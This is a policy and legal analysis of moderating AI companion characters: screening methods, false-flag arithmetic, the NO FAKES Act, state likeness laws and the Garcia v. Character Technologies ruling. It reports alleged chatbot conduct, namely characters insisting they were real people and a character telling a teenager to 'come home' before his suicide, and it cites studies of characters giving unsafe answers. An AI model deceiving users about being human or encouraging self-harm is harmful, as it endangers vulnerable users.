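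Scanning faces also intrudes much more on privacy, because the platform has to measure the face of everyone who appears in an upload. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue companies that don't. Facebook settled one such case, over its photo-tagging feature, for $650 million. The GDPR also restricts the use of biometric data to identify people. When Ellen Marsh's rejected admirer uploads her portrait, the platform cannot ask for her consent because it does not know who she is. It would have to scan her face without consent to detect the misuse.

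A platform can reduce this problem by scanning only pictures that another check has already flagged, comparing them only with people who enrolled, and deleting the template straight afterwards. It would still lack Marsh's consent, so hashing known photographs is the better default. Nomi avoids most of the problem because its users can't share their characters or upload a picture for the software to copy a likeness from.

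### Reading the description against a written rule

A language model can read everything the creator typed, along with the platform's rule, and answer whether the character portrays a real person, who that person is, and whether the text expresses admiration for a crime. The platform can then publish the character, refuse it or send it to a moderator with the relevant passage marked. Unlike a blocklist, a model can distinguish a historian character who discusses Klebold from a boyfriend character named Klebold. It may also recognise a real attack from the details of a scenario that names nobody.

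There is fairly good evidence that models can classify characters accurately. Wei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label characters' jobs, personalities and relationships to the user from their public text. They checked 100 characters by hand and agreed with the labels in 96 per cent of cases. Judging whether a portrayal glorifies someone is harder than identifying a character's job, though, so platforms should expect a higher error rate.

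Characters often come with little text to screen. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected about three million characters and found that only 33 per cent had a long description and 4 per cent a "definition", the field with room for detailed instructions. The 4 per cent figure may be too low, since creators can hide definitions from other users. Nearly every character has a greeting, but a short one may give no clue to whom the character portrays. A model is also no better than a blocklist at recognising a private person such as Ellen Marsh, though it can flag a supposedly invented dentist who has a full name, a town and a clinic.

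Screening a public character intrudes little on its creator's privacy, because the creator has chosen to publish it. Private characters are more sensitive, because people may put details of their own lives and relationships into them.

### Checks during conversation

A filter can also check the user's messages and the model's replies during the chat, then block a reply, show a warning or change how the model responds. Chai, another companion app, told eSafety that it switches to a different model trained to say that the request is inappropriate. These checks catch characters whose descriptions are innocent but who turn sexual or violent once the chat begins. They are also the only way to enforce a rule that a celebrity character must say it is AI whenever someone asks.

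Fiction causes many of the errors. Chai said it avoids software that looks for negative emotion because that is "technically inappropriate" for storytelling, where characters are often angry or frightened. Instead, it tries to classify what the user wants from the conversation. Kieserman and colleagues found Character.AI users complaining about both too much sexual content and too little, so no single setting will please everyone.

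Reading conversations intrudes on privacy more than any other method here except face matching, because people tell companion chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and a moderator may read whatever the filter flags.

### Hiding characters, stopping copies and checking consent

A platform can leave a doubtful character online but remove it from search and recommendations. Chai does this when its classifiers judge a character inappropriate for children. The platform already has the data it needs, and wrongly hiding a character does less damage than wrongly deleting it, because the creator can still use the character and send people the link. Hiding is therefore a sensible response to a weak signal, but it is the wrong response to the Marsh character, since her admirer could send the link to her colleagues.

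**Stay-down** uses the name, picture and text of each removed character to look for copies. The platform can store hashes of the pictures so that it doesn't have to keep photographs people wanted removed. The main risk is that after removing one bad character of a politician, the platform blocks every later one, including fair satire. The platform should therefore record why it removed each character, and block the name itself only if the character was of a private person or a killer.

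An impersonation rule depends on whether the person agreed to the character, and only verified consent establishes that. A public figure could post a code from an official account, and a private person could record a short video holding up a number. Relatives of someone who has died could send a death certificate and proof of kinship, though an impostor might forge these and an honest relative might not have them to hand. Thieves want identity documents, so the platform should delete them once it has made a decision. It should also require much less proof to remove a character than to publish one, so that Marsh, for example, would not have to send her passport to stop a stranger from using her face.

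### Why most flags can be wrong

Character.AI has said that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day. Suppose there are 200,000, of which 100 break the rule, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will correctly flag 95 characters and wrongly flag 1,999, so fewer than 5 per cent of the 2,094 flagged characters will break the rule.

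The filter is quite accurate, but permitted characters outnumber forbidden ones by almost 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate means that most flagged characters are permitted. If the platform deleted every character the filter flagged, it would wrongly delete about 730,000 a year.

Suppose a second review covers only the flagged characters, keeps 95 per cent of the correct flags and removes 95 per cent of the wrong ones.

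| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the filter | 95 | 1,999 | 4.5% |
| After the second review | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The second review adds about five missed violations a day but removes nearly 1,900 false positives, which makes human review feasible. At two minutes each, reading all 2,094 characters flagged each day would take about 490 hours a week, roughly three-quarters of the working time of Character.AI's 16 moderators. Reading only the 190 a day still flagged after the second review would take slightly more than one moderator's full working week.

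A second review only works if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second language model that reads the same three lines will probably miss the same characters, whereas searching for the name or looking at the picture adds new information. About ten forbidden characters a day would still get through, so the platform would also need user reports.

Real platforms may do better or worse than this. Character.AI told eSafety that it measures precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of violations it catches), but the regulator's report gives neither figure.

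Wrong flags also drive users away. In 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, users complained of adverts, usage limits and frustrating guardrails. A study described in the University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads* recommends that generative AI platforms explain their decisions, involve users in appeals and use warnings instead of blocks where they can. A warning suits a creator who has left the label off a parody, but the platform should hold back a character of a murdered child until someone has checked it.

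### A sample rule and six characters

A platform could adopt a rule like this:

1. A character of a real person needs that person's verified consent. If the person died less than 70 years ago, the next of kin may consent instead.
2. Parody of adult public figures, and comment on them, needs no consent if the character carries a label, uses no realistic photograph or cloned voice, contains nothing sexual, and says it is not the real person whenever a user asks.
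3. No character may portray anyone who has committed or ordered murder, terrorism or sexual abuse since 1914, or whom the authorities have publicly named as a suspect. Consent makes no difference.
4. A character of a dead private person must stay private, and only people whom the next of kin approve may use it.

The **romantic school shooter** breaks clause 3 whatever its tone, so a list of names and photographs can do most of the work.

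The **classroom Hitler** character breaks the same clause, so the rule blocks a teacher with a good purpose. But the platform can't tell from a character's description whether there is a class or a teacher. The teacher can still use a historian character or a service built for schools.

Clause 2 allows a **celebrity parody**, such as a cartoon pop star who answers every question by announcing another re-recorded album. A language model can check the label and picture before publication, but only checks during conversation can show whether the character stays within the rule.

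Clause 3 also covers the **accused killer**. If a court acquits him, the platform should take his name off the list, and a character based on him would then need his consent, as it would for anyone else. Some governments call their opponents terrorists, so a platform that accepted every government's charges would ban satire of dissidents and satire by them. The platform should act only on charges from authorities whose courts it has reason to trust.

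Clause 1 allows a **person's own clone** once the platform has confirmed the requester's identity. The person must be able to switch it off later. A convicted murderer could not publish one, because clause 3 overrides consent.

A **parent's private memorial** to a dead child meets clause 4 if the next of kin agree. Automated screening would probably still flag it, especially if the child was murdered and the name is on a blocklist. The platform therefore has to record its approval so that the parent isn't told their child's name breaks the rules.

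JanitorAI avoids much of this work because it bans characters of private people even with consent, so it never has to verify anyone. The ban would block the memorial, and it would also block the clone unless its maker was a celebrity. A small company may reasonably accept that limitation.

### Research on the safety of character platforms

To compare characters, Wei and colleagues tested the 100 most popular and 100 randomly chosen others on each of 16 platforms. They divided the same 5,000 questions among the characters in each group, 50 to each, and a separate model rated the answers for safety. Joyland gave unsafe answers to about 80 per cent of the questions and LoveScape to just under 39 per cent, so a company's choices make a large difference.

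Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of those. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters scored about 13 percentage points worse than their platform's average, and humble or optimistic ones about 10 points better. This suggests that a character's description affects the model's answers even on unrelated subjects. A villain character should be rude, but staying in character doesn't require giving users working advice on fraud.

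The researchers then trained a program to pick out the least safe characters from features such as popularity, occupation and personality. It scored 0.81 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. That score is promising for warning labels, but it overstates how well such a program would work as a filter. The researchers left out the characters in the middle, which are the hardest to classify. Unsafe characters were also fairly common by their definition, which covered any character that scored more than one standard deviation above average, usually about one in six. In the example above, only one character in 2,000 broke the rule. The program also predicts only whether a character gives unsafe answers, so it could miss one that impersonates a dead girl but answers safely.

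These tests used isolated questions. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used longer exchanges, in which nine simulated users worked through 25 scenarios, mainly on Replika. The researchers repeated the test on Character.AI and collected 1,586 pairs of messages and replies. Of those replies, 46.9 per cent were emotionally neutral and 15.1 per cent were caring. The researchers chose two mild characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, because characters with names such as "Alice the Bully" could have inflated the harm rate. This made the comparison with Replika fairer, but the results provide little information about the characters that worry people most. Neither study tested whether platforms could find characters of real people. Such a test would require researchers to submit these characters and record how many the platform stopped.

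### Reviewing popular characters or all of them

A platform would need nearly 1,200 full-time moderators to spend two minutes on each of 200,000 new characters a day. They would spend most of their time on characters that hardly anyone uses. In Kieserman and colleagues' random sample of 1,000 characters, the median character had 796 interactions, counting messages from all users. In their sample of the 1,468 most popular characters, the median was 28.8 million. One moderator could review all 1,468 in about six weeks, at ten minutes each.

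Reviewing popular characters first is a good use of reviewers' time, especially since Wei and colleagues found that they tend to be less safe. It also suits glorification, because much of the harm depends on the character having an audience. Once a new character has received a set number of messages, a platform could stop recommending it until a person has reviewed it.

A threshold low enough to catch characters of mass killers could leave moderators with a large backlog. The Harris character recommended on Character.AI's homepage had more than 157,400 chats, but the most popular Lanza character had only about 27,000. A threshold of 20,000 would catch both, but it would also flag half of the 784,137 characters that Kieserman and colleagues collected through the site's directory. At two minutes each, reviewing those alone would take 16 moderators about five months. A language model could screen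 them first and refer only the doubtful ones to moderators.

A character that impersonates a real person can do harm before it becomes popular. Jennifer Crecente's character had 69 chats when her father found it, and the Marsh character could harm her with a single reader if that reader were her employer. A platform should therefore check any character with a real person's full name and photograph before publishing it, and review characters for glorification as they become popular.

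## The NO FAKES Act and other laws on digital replicas

The United States has no federal right of publicity, and state protection is uneven, especially for the dead, according to the encyclopedia entry *No Fakes Act*. In July 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) is the bill that has come closest to passing. It would cover cloned voices and AI-generated pictures of real people, but not most characters on companion platforms, which consist of text, a name and an ordinary photograph.

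### The bill in Congress

The law firm Manatt's summary, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, lists four versions of the act: a discussion draft in 2023, then bills in 2024, 2025 and May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the latest version on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

On 30 September the NO FAKES Act's Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). He had voted for the bill in committee but now said it could apply to satire from sites such as The Onion. Chris Coons, its leading Democratic sponsor, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

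The NO FAKES Act had still not passed on 21 November, when Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, urged Congress to pass it (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Who would hold the right

The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) gives every individual, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. People can license the right but cannot sell it while they are alive. A living adult's licence must be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. A child's licence can last five years at most, ends when the child turns 18 and needs a court's approval.

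When someone dies, the right passes to their heirs for ten years. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show that they used the voice or likeness commercially, or allowed someone else to, in the previous two years. An album or film that is still on sale counts as use.

A singer's estate could easily meet that test, but the parents of a dead teenager usually could not. The right to Sewell Setzer's voice and likeness would therefore probably end in February 2034, ten years after he died. For people who died ten years or more before the bill became law, heirs would have to prove recent use and register within 90 days of the law taking effect. This would apply to Drew Crecente, whose daughter died in 2006. The charity in her name might help him prove use if it shows her picture publicly, but its website may not count as use in commerce.

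### What platforms would have to do

A right holder would send a written notice to the agent the platform has registered with the Copyright Office. The notice would have to identify the person and the material, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The platform would then have to remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and notify both the right holder and the user who posted it. The bill sets no deadline in hours or days.

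Services that mainly publish users' uploads would also have a stay-down duty to remove later copies that match the "digital fingerprint" (for example, a hash) of a replica they took down. The fingerprint must be effectively certain not to match different material, which almost eliminates false positives but limits the duty to copies of the same file. A new sentence from the same voice clone would have a new fingerprint, so the duty would not cover it. Platforms would have no other duty to look for replicas.

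It is unclear whether the stay-down duty would apply to companion platforms. It covers services that "predominantly" give the public access to what users upload. On Character.AI, users upload descriptions and pictures, but the company's software produces the replies and voices. A platform outside that category could voluntarily register an agent and follow the takedown procedure. Otherwise, it would be liable for failing to promptly remove an unauthorised replica that it knew about or deliberately avoided knowing about.

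The U.S. Senate text would also let a complainant get a subpoena from a court clerk ordering the platform to identify the uploader. Drew Crecente had asked Character.AI to keep its data on whoever made his daughter's character. The subpoena would give a parent a way to get such data, provided the character contained a replica. The bill's text also classifies it as an intellectual property law, so Section 230 would not protect platforms from these claims.

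### Exceptions and penalties

The bill exempts replicas in news and sports coverage, in documentaries and biographical works, and in genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody. A biographical work may include some fiction, but it loses the exemption if it gives the false impression that the person took part. The bill also exempts fleeting uses. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit material.

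Under the NO FAKES Act, a disclaimer would not be a defence, so Meta's "parody" label would not protect a Taylor Swift character with her cloned voice unless the character really was a parody. This rule is better than Meta's because it depends on what the character does.

An individual who published an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work. A platform would owe at least $25,000 per work if it had tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules. If it had not, it would owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work. Victims could instead claim their actual losses and the violator's profits if these came to more. Anyone who sent a false takedown notice would owe at least $25,000.

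### Three versions of Ellen Marsh

The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. The replica must also either present a performance or appearance that never happened or fundamentally alter a real one. Suppose the man who made the Ellen Marsh character publishes three versions of it.

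In one character, he uses her name, her workplace and the invented apology, with a drawing of a tooth as its picture. This character has neither her voice nor her face, so the bill does not cover it, however well the text imitates her. The title of Donaldson's (2026) law firm alert, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, includes "name", but the bill does not protect names.

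In another, he adds the portrait from her clinic's website. The bill probably does not cover this either, because a camera made the picture and Marsh posed for it. Cropping it would not change its fundamental character. The same reasoning excludes Jennifer Crecente's yearbook photograph. The photographer could complain of copyright infringement, but the person in the picture normally could not. The bill would cover a realistic AI-generated portrait of Marsh. This distinction is odd, because the real photograph identifies her at least as well.

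In the last version he clones her voice from a video about flossing. The clone fits the definition if it is realistic and people who know her would recognise it. The platform might argue that a private call does not make the voice available to the public, although anyone can open the character and hear it. The bill separately forbids services "primarily designed" to produce replicas of a specific person without permission, and a court could treat the character itself as such a service. A company that only offers a general voice tool would be safe.

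The bill would therefore cover the voice clone that lawyers for Sewell Setzer's family described, but not the characters' text or any genuine photographs of him.

### State laws on names, photographs and voices

Unlike the federal bill, older state laws protect names. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice, photograph or likeness without consent on a product, or to advertise or sell something. The minimum award is $750. Marsh would have to show that the character is a product or helps to sell one, which is difficult when nobody subscribes to a platform because of her. California's courts also recognise a claim for using someone's identity to one's own advantage, "commercially or otherwise". This claim would suit her better, though she would still face a free speech defence.

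These older laws are less reliable on cloned voices. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court decided that section 3344 covered only a person's actual voice, not an imitation. It still let the singer Bette Midler sue over a soundalike in a car advert, because California's case law protected the distinctive voice of a widely known singer. That protection would not help a dentist. New York's statute, which forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, may be more useful. In 2025 a federal judge let two voice actors use it to sue Lovo, a company they accused of selling AI copies of their voices.

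Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, explicitly defines a voice to include a simulation. It makes people liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness when they know the person has not authorised it, even if they did not use it in an advert. This covers the cloned voice and may well cover the clinic portrait. The Act protects a name alone only against uses such as advertising, selling and fundraising. Heirs hold the right for ten years, and after that for as long as they continue to use it commercially, much as in the federal bill.

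California's AB 1836, which took effect in January 2025, requires heirs' consent to use a digital replica of a dead person's voice or likeness in a film, recording or similar work, and sets minimum damages of $10,000. Protection lasts 70 years after death, but only for people whose identity had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. New York's protection lasts 40 years after death and covers people who lived in the state when they died. Its replica clause at first applied only to performers, and a conspicuous disclaimer was enough to avoid liability. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that requires consent from heirs or executors for commercial uses.

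California and New York have also passed laws on contracts that let employers replace performers with replicas, but those laws do not affect a character that a fan makes without a contract.

| | Name and text only | Real photograph | Cloned voice | After death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | No | Probably not | Yes | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
| California, ordinary right of publicity | If used commercially | If used commercially | Well-known voices | 70 years, if commercially valuable |
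| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | If used commercially | Probably | Yes | 10 years, then while in commercial use |
| California, AB 1836 | No | No | Dead people only | 70 years, if commercially valuable |
| New York | If used commercially | If used commercially | Possibly | 40 years, if commercially valuable |

The federal bill would override some state laws on replicas in expressive works, but not those that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's act would therefore stay in force, as would AB 1836, which took effect on 1 January 2025. New York's amendment came later, so it would not be exempt. States could still pass laws about text-only characters, because these contain no replica.

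### Denmark's bill and the FTC's proposal

Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to give everyone a right against realistic digital imitations of themselves. The culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, presented it as a promise that people's bodies, voices and faces belong to them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As AI deepfakes spread, Denmark plans to give individual citizens copyright ownership* (2025). The plan exempts parody and satire. Global Law Experts lists the traits it would protect, including face, voice, gait and gestures. All are physical, so this law would not cover the name-only Marsh character either.

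Denmark's government meant its change to the law on deepfakes to take effect on 31 March 2026, according to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026), published that same month, still describes the change as a proposal, so it is safer not to treat it as law in force. The article calls the plan "fundamentally flawed" because it puts the protection in the Copyright Act. Copyright rewards people for creating works, and people don't create their own faces. Deepfake victims mostly lose dignity and privacy, which personality rights already exist to protect. A property right also suits people who want to license their face better than people who want to be left alone. The same criticism applies to the NO FAKES Act.

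The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has an impersonation rule that forbids posing as a government agency or a business. The rule took effect in April 2024. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to cover impersonation of individuals, and it held a hearing on the proposal in January 2025. It does not appear to have adopted the extension.

Such a rule could cover a character that has only a name and text, because someone can pose as Taylor Swift without using her face. But the rule concerns deception in commerce. It might apply to a Swift character that claims to be the singer and persuades a fan to pay for something, but it would not apply to the Marsh character if the page made clear that an AI was talking. Marsh also could not sue under the rule, since the FTC enforces it.

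### Supporters and critics of the NO FAKES Act

Performers' unions and record labels want one national right instead of a patchwork of state laws. According to Galindo, Lourd argues that existing principles of copyright and licensing should extend to AI, and that ordinary people who post online need control as much as stars do. The record labels' trade body, the RIAA, cites support from several industries and in the White House's plan for AI legislation in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act*, from Representative Salazar's office, lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the anti-sexual-violence group RAINN, OpenAI and YouTube among the backers.

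The bill helps bereaved families most by covering the dead whether or not their identities had commercial value. If someone cloned her dead son's voice, a mother would have a federal claim for ten years, wherever she lived, and could make the platform act without going to court.

Critics mainly fear that platforms would delete lawful material. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill adds another layer of internet censorship and fails to target the real privacy harms. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sees a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposes the bill.

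The bill gives platforms an incentive to remove characters that may be satire. Suppose a user publishes a character that mocks a senator in the senator's cloned voice, and the senator's staff send a notice. If the platform leaves the character up and a court later decides it was not satire, the platform owes at least $25,000 and the senator's legal fees. If it removes the character, it loses very little. The bill reduces the penalty for a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a replica, but not for one that reasonably believed it was satire.

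The 2026 draft tries to answer this objection. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, says the draft adds a counter-notice, which lets the person who posted the material object to its removal. The platform may then restore the material after 14 days unless the complainant sues, but it does not have to. The counter-notice needs a notarised signature and an address, and the platform must send a copy to the complainant, so someone who had mocked a powerful politician might well prefer not to contest the removal. The $25,000 penalty for false notices should discourage some abuse, especially since it also covers people who send a notice without considering in good faith whether an exception applies. But the creator of a free chatbot may not be able to afford a lawyer to claim the penalty.

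Heirs could also misuse the right. They could license a dead actor for films the actor would have refused, or sell the right to a stranger. The ten-year limit on licences applies only while the person is alive. The 2023 draft gave heirs the right for 70 years without renewal. The current renewal system is an improvement, because unused rights lapse after ten years, but it also rewards the estates that exploit the dead most actively.

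Small sites would face much the same duties as YouTube, which already has software for matching uploads. If a small platform failed to register an agent within 90 days and was then sued, the court would presume bad faith, which exposes the platform to the highest penalties. Platforms would have to act as soon as is "feasible for that provider", which gives small ones some leeway but not an exemption. Chub AI, which had no dedicated safety staff when Australia's regulator asked, would have to appoint someone to handle notices if it hosted voices or realistic AI pictures, but the bill would not affect its text cards.

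Other critics got more of what they wanted. The 2026 draft exempts libraries, archives and research institutions, as the title of IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) suggests. The committee then added protection for replicas that resemble an obscure person by coincidence, and excluded material that players make in video games.

### Killers as right holders

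The bill would give Nikolas Cruz, the Parkland school shooter, the same right over his voice and face as Taylor Swift. He could demand the removal of a cloned voice, or license one for a boyfriend character. The families of the people he killed would have no say in either decision. Luigi Mangione would have the right too, and as an accused man he would have good reason to use it to protect his chance of a fair trial. Because the law is based on consent, it would treat his request the same way as one from a convicted killer who wants better publicity.

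The NO FAKES Act would not cover most characters based on mass killers, because they consist of text and a real photograph. The copyright in a selfie like the one used for the Salvador Ramos character would normally have passed to the killer's heirs.

Victims' families have tried to take control of a killer's identity before. After a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murdering Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman, a civil jury found him liable for their deaths. In 2006 Goldman's father asked a California court to transfer Simpson's right of publicity to him as part payment of the damages, but the judge refused. The U.S. Senate text would rule out such a transfer of the new federal right, because a living person could not lose the right through a court order or bankruptcy. This would protect killers as well as indebted actors. Some states' laws direct a criminal's profits from the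 crime to the victims. These laws might let families claim Cruz's licence fee, but they would not prevent the character from being offered.

After a killer's death, the right passes to his heirs, usually his parents. Many would presumably want the characters removed, and for ten years they could demand the removal of cloned voices. Less scrupulous heirs could sell licences to fans. Harris, Klebold, Lanza and Rodger died more than ten years ago, so nobody could use the bill against replicas of them unless their heirs could prove recent commercial use.

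The parents of the children Lanza murdered could object only to replicas of their own children. The children died the same morning he did, so the parents' rights would also have lapsed unless they could show that they had recently used their child's voice or face commercially.

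## Garcia v. Character Technologies: free speech and liability

Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. His mother's lawsuit was the first in the United States to raise the question of whether the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects what a chatbot writes. He talked mostly to fictional characters, so the case did not involve impersonating real people or glorifying killers. But the same law would apply if a state tried to ban characters of school shooters or a family sued over one.

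### Garcia's claims

In her *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Megan Garcia's account of her son's last months. He talked to characters presented as a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of these chats were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Targaryen character. He left his school basketball team, and a therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In his last messages he asked what the character would say if he could "come home" right away, and it told him to do so.

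Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. Both founders had developed chatbots at Google, which later supplied their company's computing power. In August 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's model.

Garcia's original complaint (2024) included claims of strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Garcia argued that the app was defective because it did not confirm users' ages and its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering. Many characters also insisted they were real people. The app displayed a small warning that characters made everything up, but she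 called it ineffective, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

### The right to receive a chatbot's words

Character Technologies asked Conway to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether she could legally win on them. The company argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. It cited earlier lawsuits over Ozzy Osbourne's music and the game Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reported.

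The company's best argument was that listeners have their own right to hear speech, "regardless of its source", as it put it in a brief quoted by the National Constitution Center. This argument did not require a chatbot to have rights. The Supreme Court protected listeners in this way in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American readers, not those of the foreign governments that sent the propaganda. Similarly, an adult who has spent months writing a story with the Daenerys character would lose something if a court made the company change her, whoever or whatever writes her lines.

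Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law, is sympathetic to the company but uneasy about this defence. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he notes that the defence let the company avoid saying whether it was the publisher, which could help it in other cases, such as defamation suits. But the company also gave up some of its strongest arguments and had to defend a listener's right to receive words that had allegedly addicted him and contributed to his death.

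Garcia's side replied that chatbot output is not speech. Grigic, in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, summarises a brief that law students at the University of Colorado wrote for three youth organisations. The students argued that a model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent, and that copyright law already does not protect work with no human author. The weakness of this reply is that people do shape the output, since developers choose the training material and reward certain answers, and users ask for what they want.

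Garcia had a better reply available, because several of her complaints did not depend on what counts as speech. A company can check a user's age, add a way to report abuse and let users block sexual material without denying adults any content they want.

### What Conway decided in May 2025

Conway let every claim but one proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' free speech rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law that discriminated against its young male customers. But the company had to show that the chatbots' output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that it was. She thought the company had compared its characters to video game characters without explaining how they were alike.

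She also relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model. Barrett wrote only for herself and did not answer the question.

Courthouse News reported that Conway had said the models "are not speech", but she decided only that the company had not yet proved that they were. The company could have made the argument again with more evidence.

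Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's product liability claims arose from defects in the app, not from "ideas or expressions" within it. Garcia could therefore bring product liability claims over the missing age checks and reporting tools, but not over the ideas in a sexual or suicidal conversation. Conway drew on cases such as *James v. Meow Media* (2002), in which the parents of three girls murdered at a Kentucky high school sued companies whose games, films and websites the killer had used. The appeals court refused to treat the ideas in that material as products.

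Goldman calls the distinction between design and content "illusory", because nobody can discuss a defect without discussing what the app does. He is right about the stuttering, which is a way of writing dialogue, but software can check a user's age without reading any messages. Goldman also argued that the government could not require age checks online, but a month after the order the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic sites.

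Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She noted that Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact, and that the conduct must target the plaintiff or happen in the plaintiff's presence. These requirements would be a serious obstacle for a parent like Drew Crecente if he sued in Florida.

The order did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death, since nobody had yet tested the evidence. Google stayed in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it helped build the product and knew of the danger. Conway postponed deciding whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders, and she did not discuss Section 230.

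### The settlement

Character Technologies asked for permission to make an immediate appeal, but the case settled before any appeals court ruled on the speech question. In January 2026, the company, its founders and Google agreed "in principle" to settle, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). They also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

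Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other judges need not follow. A federal judge in Illinois had already ruled the other way in a similar dispute, *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, in April 2025. That judge rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because the First Amendment protects games that hold players' attention. The question will come up again, since families have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. AEI, a free-market think tank, counts seven such suits filed in November 2025 by one of the law firms that represented Garcia.

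### Civil liberties objections to the ruling

FIRE, a free speech group, supported the company's request for an early appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that if chatbot output is not speech, a government could order every AI system to stop criticising officials, or to leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black pilots of the Second World War, out of a student's history project. FIRE also argues that denying that the output is speech is inconsistent with the defamation suits several people have brought against AI companies, because defamation requires a false statement, and a statement is speech.

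FIRE also fears that companies would make their models bland to avoid being sued. Courts have long shared this worry. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that television networks had addicted a boy to violent programmes and so led him to kill. The judge refused to hold broadcasters responsible for how the most sensitive viewer might react.

The youth organisations had argued before the ruling that First Amendment questions depend on facts a court does not yet have when it considers a motion to dismiss. Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, has stressed that a chatbot's messages are not human expression, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025*. He thereby answers FIRE's point about the chatbot, but not its point about the people who build and use it.

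FIRE is probably right that the output should count as speech, because it would be dangerous for any government to have the power to censor chatbots. But treating it as speech would not have ended Garcia's case, because the law can regulate the products and business practices that often accompany speech. A company can have a duty to children to check users' ages even if the First Amendment protects everything its characters write.

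### A law against glorifying killers

A court would probably strike down a state law against offering a character that presents a mass murderer as admirable or desirable. A person wrote the character description, and publishing it is speech under any legal theory, even if the model's replies were not.

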